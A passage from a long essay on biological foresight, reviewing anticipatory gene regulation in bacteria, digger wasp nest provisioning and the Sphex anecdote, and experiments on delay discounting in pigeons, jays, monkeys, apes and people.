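The mutant is in the same position in all three cases, because it can't tell a place that is getting better from one that is merely good.

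Every term in the formula refers to the past. If two cells have both just met 10, 11, 12 and 13 units, both have D = 2 and the same chance of tumbling, even if one is about to reach a rich patch of food and the other is about to swim into empty water. The rule works because diffusion smooths out jumps in concentration, so conditions that have been improving will usually improve for a little longer. The cell benefits from this regularity without needing to represent it.

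Berg's simulated cells had only this weighting of the past, random numbers and the jostling of water molecules. They drifted up the gradient at an average of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of their swimming speed. Four seconds of memory are therefore enough to climb a gradient, though real cells may do more than the simulated ones.

Looking further ahead would probably not help much. The jostling can turn a cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds, so it couldn't follow a straight route for a minute even if it had planned one. A patch of nutrients a tenth of a millimetre across can also disperse in the ocean within 10 to 20 minutes, according to Nguyen, Lara-Gutiérrez and Stocker (2020) in *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*. A longer memory has a drawback too, because forty seconds would cover about 36 runs in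 a normally swimming cell, most of them in directions that no longer matter.

### Preparing for the next sugar

Climbing a gradient benefits a bacterium within seconds or minutes, but some bacterial responses prepare for conditions further in the future. As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it meets lactose first and maltose later. In *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (2009), Mitchell and colleagues reported that lactose switches on genes for using maltose before any maltose has arrived. Strains that they kept on lactose in the laboratory, without maltose afterwards, lost the response. *E. coli* also meets warmth and then low oxygen when an animal swallows it, and it responds to a rise in temperature as if oxygen were about to run low.

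Biologists call this anticipatory gene regulation, and it is also anticipatory in Rosen's sense. A cell that has never been exposed to maltose can respond in the same way.

Not every sugar fits the pattern. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, studied six sugars and a fatty acid whose concentrations vary along the gut. They predicted which nutrients would switch the genes for others on or off if the bacteria had adapted to the order in which they meet them, then measured gene activity. The measurements matched 67% of the predicted anticipatory responses. Galactose, which like lactose is plentiful early in the gut, suppresses the maltose genes, the opposite of what they predicted.

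Rai and colleagues used a chemical to cause random mutations and found mutants in which galactose switched the maltose genes on, so the bacterium could have evolved this response. But in competition with their parent strain, the mutants were 12% to 20% less fit, both when the two sugars arrived together and when maltose came an hour later. Rai and colleagues conclude that the harm of making the maltose proteins early outweighs the benefit. That is plausible, though the competition took place in laboratory medium and the balance may differ in a gut. There is also a risk of explaining every result after the fact, by calling a response anticipation if it matches the environment and saying that anticipation would have lowered fitness if it doesn't.

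An evolution experiment reduces that risk, because the researchers choose the order of events. *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli* (Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2022) describes bacteria grown alternately in rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, a weedkiller that damages cells through oxidative stress. The researchers knew of no direct regulatory link between the bacterium's responses to the two. Every 12 hours, they moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium containing the other chemical, which gave the cells six or seven generations in each. Three lines of bacteria alternated like this for about 850 generations, or two months. Three control lines received only rhamnose, and three received only paraquat.

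Mahilkar and colleagues then grew cells from each line with or without rhamnose and moved them into paraquat. In all three alternating lines, the cells that had been in rhamnose grew faster. The control lines did not show this advantage. In samples stored earlier in the experiment, the advantage was absent at 300 generations but present in two of the three alternating lines by 600.

Some of the growth results are weak. One of the thresholds Mahilkar and colleagues used to mark differences in growth was p < 0.15, much looser than the usual 0.05. Their measurements of *soxS*, a gene that helps defend the cell against oxidative stress, are more convincing. Rhamnose partly switched the gene on in all three alternating lines, but not in the ancestor or any of the controls. The researchers don't know how rhamnose does this. The evolved lines had mutations in genes that influence many others, but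 none in the genes that directly control the responses to rhamnose and paraquat.

No cell in this experiment could have learned from experience that paraquat followed rhamnose, because a full cycle lasted about 13 generations. Cells with helpful mutations left more descendants, until most of the population prepared for paraquat whenever it was exposed to rhamnose.

Whether preparing early helps also depends on how long the protective protein lasts. In the mathematical model that Mahilkar and colleagues used to plan the experiment, a cell that makes a short-lived protein too early wastes most of it, because it breaks down before the stress arrives. If the protein is very durable, the best design makes it entirely in response to the first signal. If its durability is in between, the best design responds partly to each signal, though the bacteria didn't have to calculate any of this.

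### Preparing for a winter many generations away

The study with the longest delay between cue and benefit is about preparing for winter. In *Bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, Jabbur, Bratton and Johnson (2024) kept the photosynthetic cyanobacterium *Synechococcus elongatus* at a constant 30°C for eight days, with 8, 12 or 16 hours of light a day, and then put the cells on ice. Cells from the short days survived two to three times as well as the others, although they had never been cold before. A single short day made no difference, and the full effect took at least four.

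The short-day cells had changed their membrane fats in a way that keeps membranes fluid in the cold. When Jabbur and colleagues deleted the genes for the cell's daily clock, day length no longer affected survival. The cyanobacterium might therefore pass López-Díaz and Gershenson's disruption test, but a clock and a count of short days can produce this response without representing winter.

The coldest part of winter comes many generations after the shortest day for such a cell. The species can double in as little as five or six hours, though it grew more slowly in the experiment, where four short days spanned about 3.2 generations of 30 hours each. The coldest air comes about one month after the shortest day, and the coldest water about two months after it (Jabbur and Johnson, 2025, *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?*).

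| Period | Generations at 6 hours each | Generations at 30 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Four short days | 16 | 3.2 |
| Shortest day to coldest air (30 days) | 120 | 24 |
| Shortest day to coldest water (60 days) | 240 | 48 |
| A 90-day winter | 360 | 72 |

Even at the slower rate, about 48 generations separate a cell alive on the shortest day from its descendants in the coldest water. A planning horizon limited to the cell's own life would end long before then. Jabbur and colleagues explain the response by selection on the whole lineage. In Quanta Magazine's *Even a Single Bacterial Cell Can Sense the Seasons Changing* (2024), Johnson compares the response to the migration of monarch butterflies, which fly south for the winter and whose offspring make the return journey.

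The benefit may come much sooner than the table suggests. When Jabbur and colleagues moved the cells to constant light or constant darkness, the survival advantage was no longer statistically significant after 24 hours. The short days therefore probably keep renewing the protection, and some cells benefit from it during the next cold night. The cells don't seem to store a forecast for months. Jabbur and Johnson also suggest that the response evolved from older defences against the stresses of day and night. A cell that lives on sunlight risks starving during a long night, so part of the benefit could come within hours. Jabbur and Johnson call their account of the response's origins speculative, and so far they have studied only one species.

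Researchers also don't know how the count of short days passes from one generation to the next. In the John Innes Centre's *‘Ice bucket challenge’ reveals that bacteria can anticipate the seasons*, Jabbur likens the process to cells signalling to their daughters and granddaughters. She and her colleagues plan to investigate whether some compound builds up during long nights until it triggers the change. A dividing cell shares its contents between its daughters, so such a compound could carry the count forward without any cell representing the date.

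### Valuing the future or inheriting a good rule

Does a bacterium that prepares for maltose or winter value its own future, or does it only carry the results of past selection?

Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, argues that bacteria have a basic set of cognitive capacities, including valence and anticipation. Valence is the capacity to assign a value to one's surroundings relative to one's current state. Anticipation is the capacity to predict what is likely to happen next from an early stimulus. On this view, a swimming *E. coli* treats rising aspartate as good, and one that meets lactose expects maltose. Lyon thinks biologists would readily call such processes cognitive if they found them in animals more like us. Even Berg says the signal that sets his simulated cell's chance of tumbling might be called "happiness".

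A response that evolved can still involve valuing something now. People evolved a taste for sugar, for example, and they do value it. So pointing to natural selection doesn't refute her.

But a bacterium could meet her definitions of valence and anticipation without giving any weight to a later outcome. She defines valence in terms of the present moment, and anticipation requires only that one event lead to a response suited to the next. A bacterium also responds to what binds to its receptors, whether or not it will feed the cell. Segall (1985), in *Chemotaxis of Escherichia coli Studied Using Iontophoretic Stimulation*, notes that cells respond to indigestible chemical relatives of attractants. People like artificial sweeteners too, but a person can learn that a sweetener has no calories and choose something else when hungry.

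These cases involve a real trade-off between present and future. Making maltose proteins early uses energy now and may speed up growth later. But selection settled the balance across lineages, as cells that balanced the two poorly left fewer descendants. Chemotaxis may contain a similar trade-off. *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise*, a theoretical paper, finds that the weighting that best gathers cells at the richest spots in the long run sends them the wrong way at first. A weighting that balances early against long-run performance closely matches the curve that Segall, Block and Berg measured. If this analysis is right, selection has built that compromise into a rule that covers only the past four seconds, and the cell can apply the rule without weighing one outcome against the other.

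These responses change over generations, which also favours past selection as the explanation. Mahilkar's lines took more than 300 generations to start preparing for paraquat, and the lactose-fed strains lost their maltose response over many generations in the laboratory. A planner would stop preparing for maltose once it had evidence that none was coming. Lyon's case would be stronger if a single bacterium did that within its lifetime, though even then the cell might only have learned to ignore a cue.

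## The digger wasp and the limits of routine

A female digger wasp digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket or caterpillar with her sting, drags it inside and lays an egg on it, so that the larva will have fresh meat when it hatches. This looks much more like planning than a bacterium's response to lactose does, but for decades philosophers and cognitive scientists used the wasp as a standard example of an animal that doesn't understand what it is doing.

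### Forty trips into the burrow

A wasp of the genus *Sphex* leaves her cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone to look around, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and that "her persistence vanquished mine and her tactics never varied".

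In *The Sphex story*, the philosopher Keijzer (2013) traces how the anecdote reached cognitive science. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, retold it in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's behaviour to a computer's subroutines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quoted Wooldridge's version repeatedly from 1973 onwards. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. He thought such behaviour was the opposite of how we see ourselves when we talk about our own consciousness. In *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett used the wasp to describe a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

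On this picture, the wasp is reactive. Arriving at the entrance with prey triggers an inspection, and finding the prey there afterwards triggers dragging it in. She doesn't need to remember that she has already inspected the burrow or to think about a larva.

### Wasps that stopped repeating

Fabre's own account included exceptions. Every wasp he tested in his first colony kept going back into the burrow to inspect it. In a second colony, a wasp stopped inspecting after two or three trials, took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, in a third place, the wasps repeated the inspection every time. Fabre concluded that repeating it was normal. Keijzer notes that Fabre gave no reason for this conclusion, though it suited his belief that God had given insects fixed instincts.

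The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test around 1900 on a wasp of another *Sphex* species. On each of three days, she dragged her grasshopper straight in after four to seven repeats. H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described both results in a single paragraph of *The Science of Life* (1931), which Keijzer identifies as Wooldridge's likely source. Wooldridge included Fabre's forty repeats but left out the Peckhams' result.

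The biologists Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann later ran the test on more wasps, some of them from the related genus *Ammophila*, which hunts caterpillars. Keijzer's review gives these results:

| Researcher | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Forty repeats by one wasp, but only two or three by a wasp in another colony |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea* | Four to seven repeats |
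| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | At most three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 of 31 wasps repeated throughout, and 10 broke the loop |

Brockmann moved each wasp's prey to up to fifteen different positions, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Besides the 22 wasps in the table, five stopped looking for their prey and four failed to finish for other reasons. Her test ended after the fifteenth position, so we don't know how long the twelve persistent wasps would have gone on. Wasps therefore don't normally repeat the routine endlessly, though long repetition is common in some species.

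Going back into the burrow may also be useful. Teschner pointed out that some wasps turn round inside the burrow to come out head first and grab the prey. A wasp that has never learned to turn round anywhere else has to go in again. She may also be checking again for parasites, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey helped to stop it getting stuck in the tunnel.

On sandy slopes, caterpillars slide away even when no experimenter moves them. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar this way six times. On the seventh attempt, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braced it with her legs while she turned.

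The cricket test is a poor measure of foresight whether or not the wasp keeps repeating her inspection. A pilot who is interrupted halfway through a safety checklist may start again from the top even though she knows what the checklist is for, so repetition doesn't show that the wasp has no idea of the inspection's purpose. If the wasp eventually stops repeating it, she might do so only because the urge to inspect weakens each time she acts on it.

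### Up to nine nests at once

Better evidence comes from what one species does over several days. *Ammophila pubescens*, apparently the wasp that Baerends tested under another name, feeds each larva in instalments as it grows, which biologists call progressive provisioning. According to Rosenheim et al. (2025), this is known in only a handful of *Ammophila* species, and more commonly the wasp brings all the food in one period, usually before the egg hatches. The results below therefore don't apply to digger wasps in general.

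Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied these wasps on heathland in Surrey and published their results in 2025. According to the abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, a female can remember the locations of up to nine nests at once, each containing one offspring.

According to a University of Exeter announcement, the mother puts one caterpillar in a new burrow, lays an egg on it and covers the entrance. Two to seven days later, she comes back to check on the larva. If it is alive, she brings up to eight more caterpillars, seals the nest and never returns. She nests in bare sand, often among hundreds of other females' nests, yet only 1.5% of 1,293 deliveries went to another female's nest.

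Mothers feed their offspring in order of age, without reopening the nests to find out whose turn it is. If a mother finds a dead larva, she lays a new egg in that nest and moves it to the end of the feeding order. She makes more mistakes when she has more offspring to choose between, or when a death has changed the order, as we would expect if she relies on a memory of limited capacity.

The researchers also swapped some of the first caterpillars for larger ones. Mothers then waited longer before bringing more food to those nests, and used the time to start new offspring. According to the abstract, they waited because they checked their offspring's needs again, not because they remembered the first caterpillar. Field's comment to the University of Exeter that wasps remember "what they fed them" is less careful. Mothers relied on memory when opening the nest would expose the offspring to parasites,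 and checked again when the risk was lower.

Baerends and his future wife had already shown that these visits affect how much food a mother brings. They built plaster nests so they could count and change the caterpillars inside. As Keijzer describes it, a mother adjusted her deliveries to the larva's growth and the number of caterpillars left. A single inspection influenced her for the rest of that day and the next.

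In a newer experiment, reported in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026) offered paralysed caterpillars to *A. pubescens* females at different stages of nesting. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps rejected the caterpillar, but just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. Oi and colleagues conclude that whether a mother takes the caterpillar depends on what she learns inside the burrow.

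That may be right, but they did not vary what the wasp found there. A fixed sequence in which finishing an inspection switches on food-gathering would produce the same jump. Wasps that had just started digging rejected every caterpillar, while 30 of 33 accepted one when the burrow was finished. This also looks like one step switching on the next. The plaster nests are stronger evidence that the contents matter, because the researchers changed them. Oi and colleagues also found that inspecting wasps had the most distinctive brain gene activity, including in genes associated with learning and memory, but they had only four such wasps.

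### Routine, memory and planning

In a fixed routine, each step triggers the next, and the animal goes through the same steps whatever happened earlier. When memory flexibly controls behavior, stored information about the past changes what the animal does next. Strategic planning requires more, because the animal must represent a later outcome, choose its present steps because of that outcome, and revise them when circumstances change.

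If Baerends's wasps were *A. pubescens*, the same species can repeat an inspection twenty times and also keep track of nine nests. We should therefore classify behaviours rather than whole animals. Dragging in a caterpillar may be close to a fixed routine in this wasp, while she uses memory flexibly to choose which nest to visit.

The choice of nest doesn't require planning, though. Suppose a mother has four nests, with eggs laid on days 1, 3, 4 and 6, and visits them by the rule "go to the nest with the oldest egg that still needs food". If the second larva dies and she replaces it on day 8, that nest moves to the end of the order. The rule uses only past dates, just as a swimming bacterium compares only past concentrations. Following the rule helps prevent starvation, but a wasp could do so without representing a starving larva.

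We don't know whether wasps use this rule. Field says that people would manage such a schedule by recalling what they had done, and that nobody yet knows how wasps do it. But even if a wasp vividly remembered a caterpillar from last week, that memory would not represent anything in the future.

The long delay before the benefit doesn't settle the question either, just as it doesn't for a squirrel burying nuts. The mother wasp leaves for good before the larva grows up, so she never sees the benefit.

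One way to look for planning would be to set up nests in which simple rules and a forecast give different answers. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Larva | Food left | Eaten per day | Food runs out in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 6 units | 2 units | 3 days |
| Middle | 3 units | 1.5 units | 2 days |
| Youngest | 2 units | 0.5 units | 4 days |

A mother that goes by age feeds the oldest larva first. One that goes by the smallest food supply feeds the youngest, and one that works out which larva will run out first feeds the middle one. If mothers that had inspected all three nests reliably chose the middle larva, we could reject the two simpler rules. But that result wouldn't establish planning, because natural selection could have produced a rule that compares the amount of food with the size of the larva, both of which a mother can sense during an inspection.

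A stronger test would present a problem that the wasp's ancestors never faced. Before young females nest, researchers could teach them that a blue marker on the heather means netting will cover the hunting ground for the next two days, and that removing the marker cancels the closure. Later, when the females have larvae to feed, the researchers would put the marker out again. A wasp that plans would first feed the larvae that would otherwise run out of food during those two days, and leave the others until later. If the researchers then removed the marker, she would return to her usual order.

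The wasp would have to get this right the first time, before she could learn it from losing larvae. If she only hunted harder when she saw blue, she would bring more food, but in the usual order. Failure would be less informative, since she might never have learned what the marker meant. Researchers have looked for this kind of foresight in jays and apes, but none of the wasp experiments above tests for it. For now, the evidence supports only flexible control by memory.

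### If the old story were true

Suppose Wooldridge was right, and every digger wasp would go on inspecting her burrow for as long as someone kept moving the cricket. She would be no less an organism, because she would still feed herself and repair her body. She might starve if the loop went on long enough, but only something that has to maintain itself can starve. The paralysed cricket is also an organism, though it can't carry out any routine.

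A digger wasp doesn't need to care for her larvae to stay alive. If she failed at every nest, she would leave no offspring, but she could be as healthy as her neighbours.

Whether a wholly fixed wasp would be an agent depends more on the theory. Keijzer suggests that the story is so memorable partly because the experimenter seems to take complete control of the wasp. He cites a study in which moving shapes stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves. But Fabre controlled only the cricket. The wasp guides her own legs and jaws every time she fetches her prey, so on Frankfurt's view she is acting. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* might exclude a wholly fixed wasp, because she would have no goals to weigh against each other.

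The digger wasp counts against the claim that an organism needs a long planning horizon, because the known facts about her scheduling require only a memory of the past few days and a look inside the burrow. She is a less certain counterexample to the idea that organisms must represent the future. A mother that keeps track of nine nests might represent something about what her larvae will need, and nobody has ruled that out. The old story, in which she merely responded to one trigger after another, would have made her a better counterexample to that idea.

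## Pigeons, jays and monkeys choosing between sooner and later

The wasp experiments tested what a mother remembers and notices, but not how much she values later outcomes. To measure that in other animals, psychologists offer a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and see how long the animal will wait. Many birds and monkeys wait only a few seconds. These short waits don't necessarily mean that the animals' horizons are only a few seconds long, because a pigeon could turn down the later food for several reasons, not all related to how it values the future. If their horizons were that short, these animals would be good counterexamples to the long-horizon claim.

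### Pigeons that gave up a choice

Ainslie (1974), in *Impulse control in pigeons*, gave pigeons a little food at once if they pecked a key, and more food later if they left it alone. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. In another version, a key of a different colour came on earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the small, immediate reward from being offered, so the pigeon had to wait for the larger one. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked the early key. They didn't peck it when doing so left the immediate reward available, so the colour alone wasn't attracting them.

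Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, varied how early pigeons could commit themselves to a larger, later reward. The pigeons always chose two seconds of access to grain now over four seconds of access after a four-second delay. They also faced an earlier choice between two keys. After T seconds, one key led to that same pair of options and the other led to only the larger reward. The pigeons kept the smaller reward available when T was short, but chose the key that ruled it out when T was long.

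The hyperbolic formula, V = A/(1 + kD), predicts this switch. If we measure the reward A in seconds of grain and set k at 1 per second for illustration, the values are:

| T, in seconds | Value of the smaller reward | Value of the larger reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/1 = 2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 10 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 4/15 = 0.27 |

The preference reverses at T = 3. For other values of k, it reverses at T = 4 − 1/k, so a pigeon with k below 0.25 would wait for the larger reward even at T = 0. An exponential discounter would make the same choice at every T.

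These commitment experiments only imply a reversal, as Ainslie acknowledges on his website, Picoeconomics. Ainslie and Herrnstein tested for one directly with six pigeons in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (1981). The pigeons preferred the smaller reward when both were close and the larger one when both were further off. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so taking the smaller reward couldn't bring the next trial sooner.

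Picoeconomics describes the three pigeons that pecked the early key as motivated to forestall their own future behaviour. Their pecking did forestall it, but they need not have pictured themselves giving in. When the early key lit up, both rewards were still some way off, and a hyperbolic curve values the larger one more at that point. Over many trials, the birds could have learned that pecking a key of this colour led to more food. A table of learned values, like the one in Samiei and colleagues' programs, could produce the same result.

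### Finding the point of indifference

James Mazur, who proposed the hyperbolic formula, also devised a way to test it. In his 1987 work with pigeons, he fixed the delay to the small reward and adjusted the delay to the large one until the bird chose each about equally often. This adjusted delay is the indifference point. Repeating the procedure with other fixed delays gives a line. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* applies the same test to a computer model and explains how to interpret the line's slope.

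For an exponential discounter, each extra second before the small reward adds exactly one second to the indifference point. For a hyperbolic discounter, it adds as many seconds as the large reward is times bigger than the small one. With a reward three times as big, and the same γ of 0.9 and k of 0.2 as in the earlier comparison of the two curves, the indifference points are:

| Delay to the small reward | Indifference point, exponential | Indifference point, hyperbolic |
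|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10.4 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 15.4 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 20.4 seconds | 40 seconds |

An experiment that always offers the small reward immediately uses only the first row, where the two kinds of discounter are almost impossible to tell apart. Mazur's pigeons produced lines steeper than exponential discounting allows.

### Monkeys, apes and people

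Stevens, Hallinan and Hauser (2005), in *The Ecology and Evolution of Patience in Two New World Monkeys*, used Mazur's method on six cotton-top tamarins and five common marmosets. Each monkey could pull one of two tools. One brought two food pellets immediately and the other brought six after a delay, during which a transparent cover kept the monkey from the food. After each session of ten choices, the researchers lengthened the delay by a second if the monkey had preferred the six pellets and shortened it by a second if it had preferred the two.

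The tamarins were indifferent at an average delay of 7.9 seconds and the marmosets at 14.4. The most patient tamarin, at 9.8 seconds, waited less than the least patient marmoset, at 10. The two species are closely related, with similar social lives and similar brain sizes relative to their bodies, but their diets differ. Marmosets spend about 70% of their feeding time on gum, which they get by scratching bark and waiting for the gum to flow. A close relative of the cotton-top tamarin spends 14%. Tamarins eat more insects, which they must grab before the insects get away.

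Stevens and colleagues suggest that feeding on gum favoured patience. This is plausible, but diet is only one of many ways in which two species can differ. They also mention that marmosets might value six pellets more than three times as much as two, which would make them wait longer without discounting any less. They consider this unlikely because a monkey's weight for its size didn't predict how long it waited, but they admit it is hard to rule out.

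Marmosets' greater patience may not extend beyond waiting for food, either. In *Will Travel for Food*, Stevens, Rosati and colleagues (2005) tested the same two species with rewards at different distances. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007) note in a later paper on apes, *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, that these monkeys' patience varies with context in ways that match how each species forages in the wild.

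Rosati and colleagues offered five chimpanzees and five bonobos a choice between two grape halves now and six later. The bonobos were indifferent between the two when the wait was 74.4 seconds, and the chimpanzees when it was 122.6 seconds. Rosati's team then offered 19 chimpanzees and 40 people a choice between two pieces of food and six, with the people picking their snack from a list. When both amounts were available immediately, the chimpanzees chose the larger 89% of the time and the people 78%. When the larger amount came two minutes later, the chimpanzees still chose it 72% of the time in their first test session, but the people chose it only 19% of the time.

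The people may have wanted the food less, although they usually took six pieces when they didn't have to wait, and their interest didn't fall as the session went on. Rosati and colleagues also tested another twenty people with money, offering 20 cents now or 60 cents after two minutes. These people waited on 57% of trials, which suggests that people could tolerate a two-minute wait but often didn't think more snacks were worth it.

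All sixty people also answered questions such as whether they would prefer $31 today or $59 in 150 days. Their answers gave an average k of 0.0116 per day. For a reward three times the size of an immediate one, the hyperbolic indifference point is 2/k, so they should wait 172 days for $60 instead of taking $20 now. The same formula turns the other waiting times into values of k:

| Choice | Delay at indifference | k per second |
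|---|---|---|
| Tamarins, 2 or 6 pellets | 7.9 seconds | 0.25 |
| Marmosets, 2 or 6 pellets | 14.4 seconds | 0.14 |
| Bonobos, 2 or 6 grape halves | 74.4 seconds | 0.027 |
| Chimpanzees, 2 or 6 grape halves | 122.6 seconds | 0.016 |
| People, $20 or $60 in a questionnaire | 172 days | 0.00000013 |

People were less patient than chimpanzees when both species had to wait for food, even though they appear about 100,000 times more patient in the last row. Much of the apparent gap between people and other animals must therefore come from the difference between answering questions about money and waiting for food.

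### Delayed food may disappear

In the wild, an animal that waits for food may never get it, because a rival may take it, the prey may escape, or a predator may interrupt the meal. If delayed food disappears at a constant rate of 10% per second, the chance that it is still there after ten seconds is e⁻¹, or 37%. Waiting ten seconds for four pellets then yields about 1.5 pellets on average, which is less than taking two now. At that loss rate, an animal should wait for double the food only if the delay is shorter than about seven seconds.

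This explains why some impatience is sensible, but perhaps not why animals are as impatient as they seem in the laboratory. Loss alone would explain the tamarins' 7.9 seconds only if delayed food disappeared at about 14% per second, so that half was gone within five seconds. That rate might be right for an insect about to fly off, but surely not for most fruit. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, point out that animals in these experiments often seem to discount food by about half for a delay of a few seconds, and that evolutionary models strongly disfavour such steep discounting.

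Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008), in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, tested the idea on captive blue jays by varying how often interruptions happened and how long they lasted. The jays' choices did not support the hypothesis. This result is evidence against the view that jays adjust their patience to the interruptions they are currently experiencing. It is weaker evidence against the view that natural selection made jays impatient because their ancestors often lost food, since a few weeks in a laboratory might not change an inherited tendency.

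### A short-sighted rule that works in the wild

In 2001, the biologists Stephens and Anderson proposed another explanation, that animals might follow a short-sighted rule because it works well where they usually look for food, and that the laboratory choice makes the rule seem like a poor one.

Suppose an animal can have two pellets after 5 seconds or four after 15, and must then wait 30 seconds before choosing again. A short-sighted rule divides the amount of food by the delay before it arrives. This gives 0.4 pellets per second for the small reward and 0.27 for the large one, so an animal following the rule takes the small reward. Over many trials, however, the 30-second wait also affects how much the animal eats. Always taking the small reward yields two pellets every 35 seconds, or about 206 an hour, while always taking the large one yields four every 45 seconds, or 320 an hour. According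 to Bateson and Kacelnik (1996), natural selection should usually favour the higher long-term rate, since it leaves an animal with more energy for reproduction and more time for other activities, such as avoiding predators.

The same food could instead come in a patch, such as a bush with berries. The animal finds two pellets five seconds after it arrives. It can then stay another ten seconds for two more, or leave, travel for 30 seconds and find two pellets five seconds after reaching the next patch. An animal following the short-sighted rule compares 2/10, or 0.2 pellets per second, for staying with 2/35, or 0.057, for leaving, so it stays. Staying is also the better option in the long run, giving the animal four pellets every 45 seconds.

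The rule does better here because an animal that leaves must wait the 30 seconds before its next food, so the rule counts them. In the paired choice, they come after the food, and the rule ignores them. The result also holds for other numbers. The rate for a full visit, 4/45, is the total food divided by the total time, so it lies between the rate for the first part, 2/35, and the rate for the second, 2/10. Staying therefore raises the long-run rate exactly when the second part has the higher rate, which is what the short-sighted rule checks. If all patches are alike, an animal facing this choice can make the best long-run decision by considering only its next food.

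In the experiment, blue jays chose between two pellets after a delay of 5 or 50 seconds and four pellets after a delay of 60 or 90 seconds, with 30 to 90 seconds between trials. In *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) report that the jays preferred the larger reward more strongly in the patch version than in the paired choice, especially when the smaller reward also had a long delay. Other researchers found similar differences in rats and monkeys, but results for people are mixed.

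But jays may not be using the short-sighted rule. Stephens and McLinn tested it again in *Choice and context* (2003). In the new patch, as Gomes-Ng and colleagues describe it, the jays got the larger reward first, then could either stay for a smaller one after a short delay or leave and get the larger one again after 60 seconds. At the moment of choice, these options were the same as in the paired choice, so a bird that looked only at the next food should have chosen the same way in both. Instead, the jays chose the larger reward much more often in the patch. A short-sighted rule can still do well in the long run, as the arithmetic shows, but that no longer explains the jays' behaviour by itself.

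Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the experiments with both kinds of patch, using six pigeons. The pigeons tended to stay whether staying brought the larger, later reward or the smaller, sooner one. They still tended to stay when staying took more effort or when the two delays were equal. The researchers suggest that the pigeons had come to associate the light for staying with food, but not the light that followed leaving. Jays, which store food in many places, may instead tend to leave. Apparent patience in a patch may therefore be a preference for staying or leaving.

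The word "impulsive" can also be misleading in these tasks. In one of the pigeons' choices, the small reward was two servings of wheat after 5 seconds and the large one was four after 60, with a 40-second wait between trials. If we ignore eating time, the small reward gives two servings every 45 seconds, or 0.044 per second, and the large one gives four every 100, or 0.040. So the "impulsive" choice brought slightly more food per second. Gomes-Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the larger reward is not always better in such designs, but keep the usual labels for consistency with earlier studies.

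### The wait after the reward

Experimenters often add a longer wait after the small reward so that an animal can't earn more by rushing through trials. Every trial then takes the same time, and the larger reward is always better in the long run. In *Postreward delays and systematic biases in measures of animal temporal discounting*, Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden (2013) object that monkeys may not understand this wait. If so, they may choose the small reward because they misjudge how long the whole trial takes, even if they value later food as much as food now.

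For example, suppose the earlier choice is between two pellets after 5 seconds and four after 15, and every trial lasts 45 seconds. The wait after the food is then 40 seconds for the small reward and 30 for the large one. An animal that counts this wait correctly compares 2/45 with 4/45 pellets per second and takes the large reward. An animal that counts only a fraction w of the wait after the food compares 2/(5 + 40w) with 4/(15 + 30w), and takes the small reward if w is below 0.1. An experimenter would conclude that it couldn't wait ten extra seconds, even though it may be trying to get as much food as possible over the whole day.

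An animal that chooses the option with the higher food rate can also produce a hyperbolic curve. If it treats every trial as lasting the delay D plus a fixed time c, its estimate of the rate for an amount of food A is A/(c + D). This is the hyperbolic value A/(1 + kD), with k = 1/c, divided by c. Every option's value is divided by the same c, which doesn't change their ranking. An animal with c = 5 seconds would therefore choose exactly like a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per second, including the preference reversals. So a reversal shows that the animal isn't discounting exponentially, but not that it values food less for being late.

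Monkeys do appear to misjudge the wait. Rhesus monkeys chose the larger reward more often when a signal showed them how long the wait after the food would be. In *Explicit Information Reduces Discounting Behavior in Monkeys*, Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) argue that missing information may help explain why animals look so impatient in laboratories, while in the wild they store food, stalk prey and travel far to good feeding sites. A later review, *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, finds very little evidence that choosing the sooner reward reflects impulsivity, and suggests that animals may discount only weakly.

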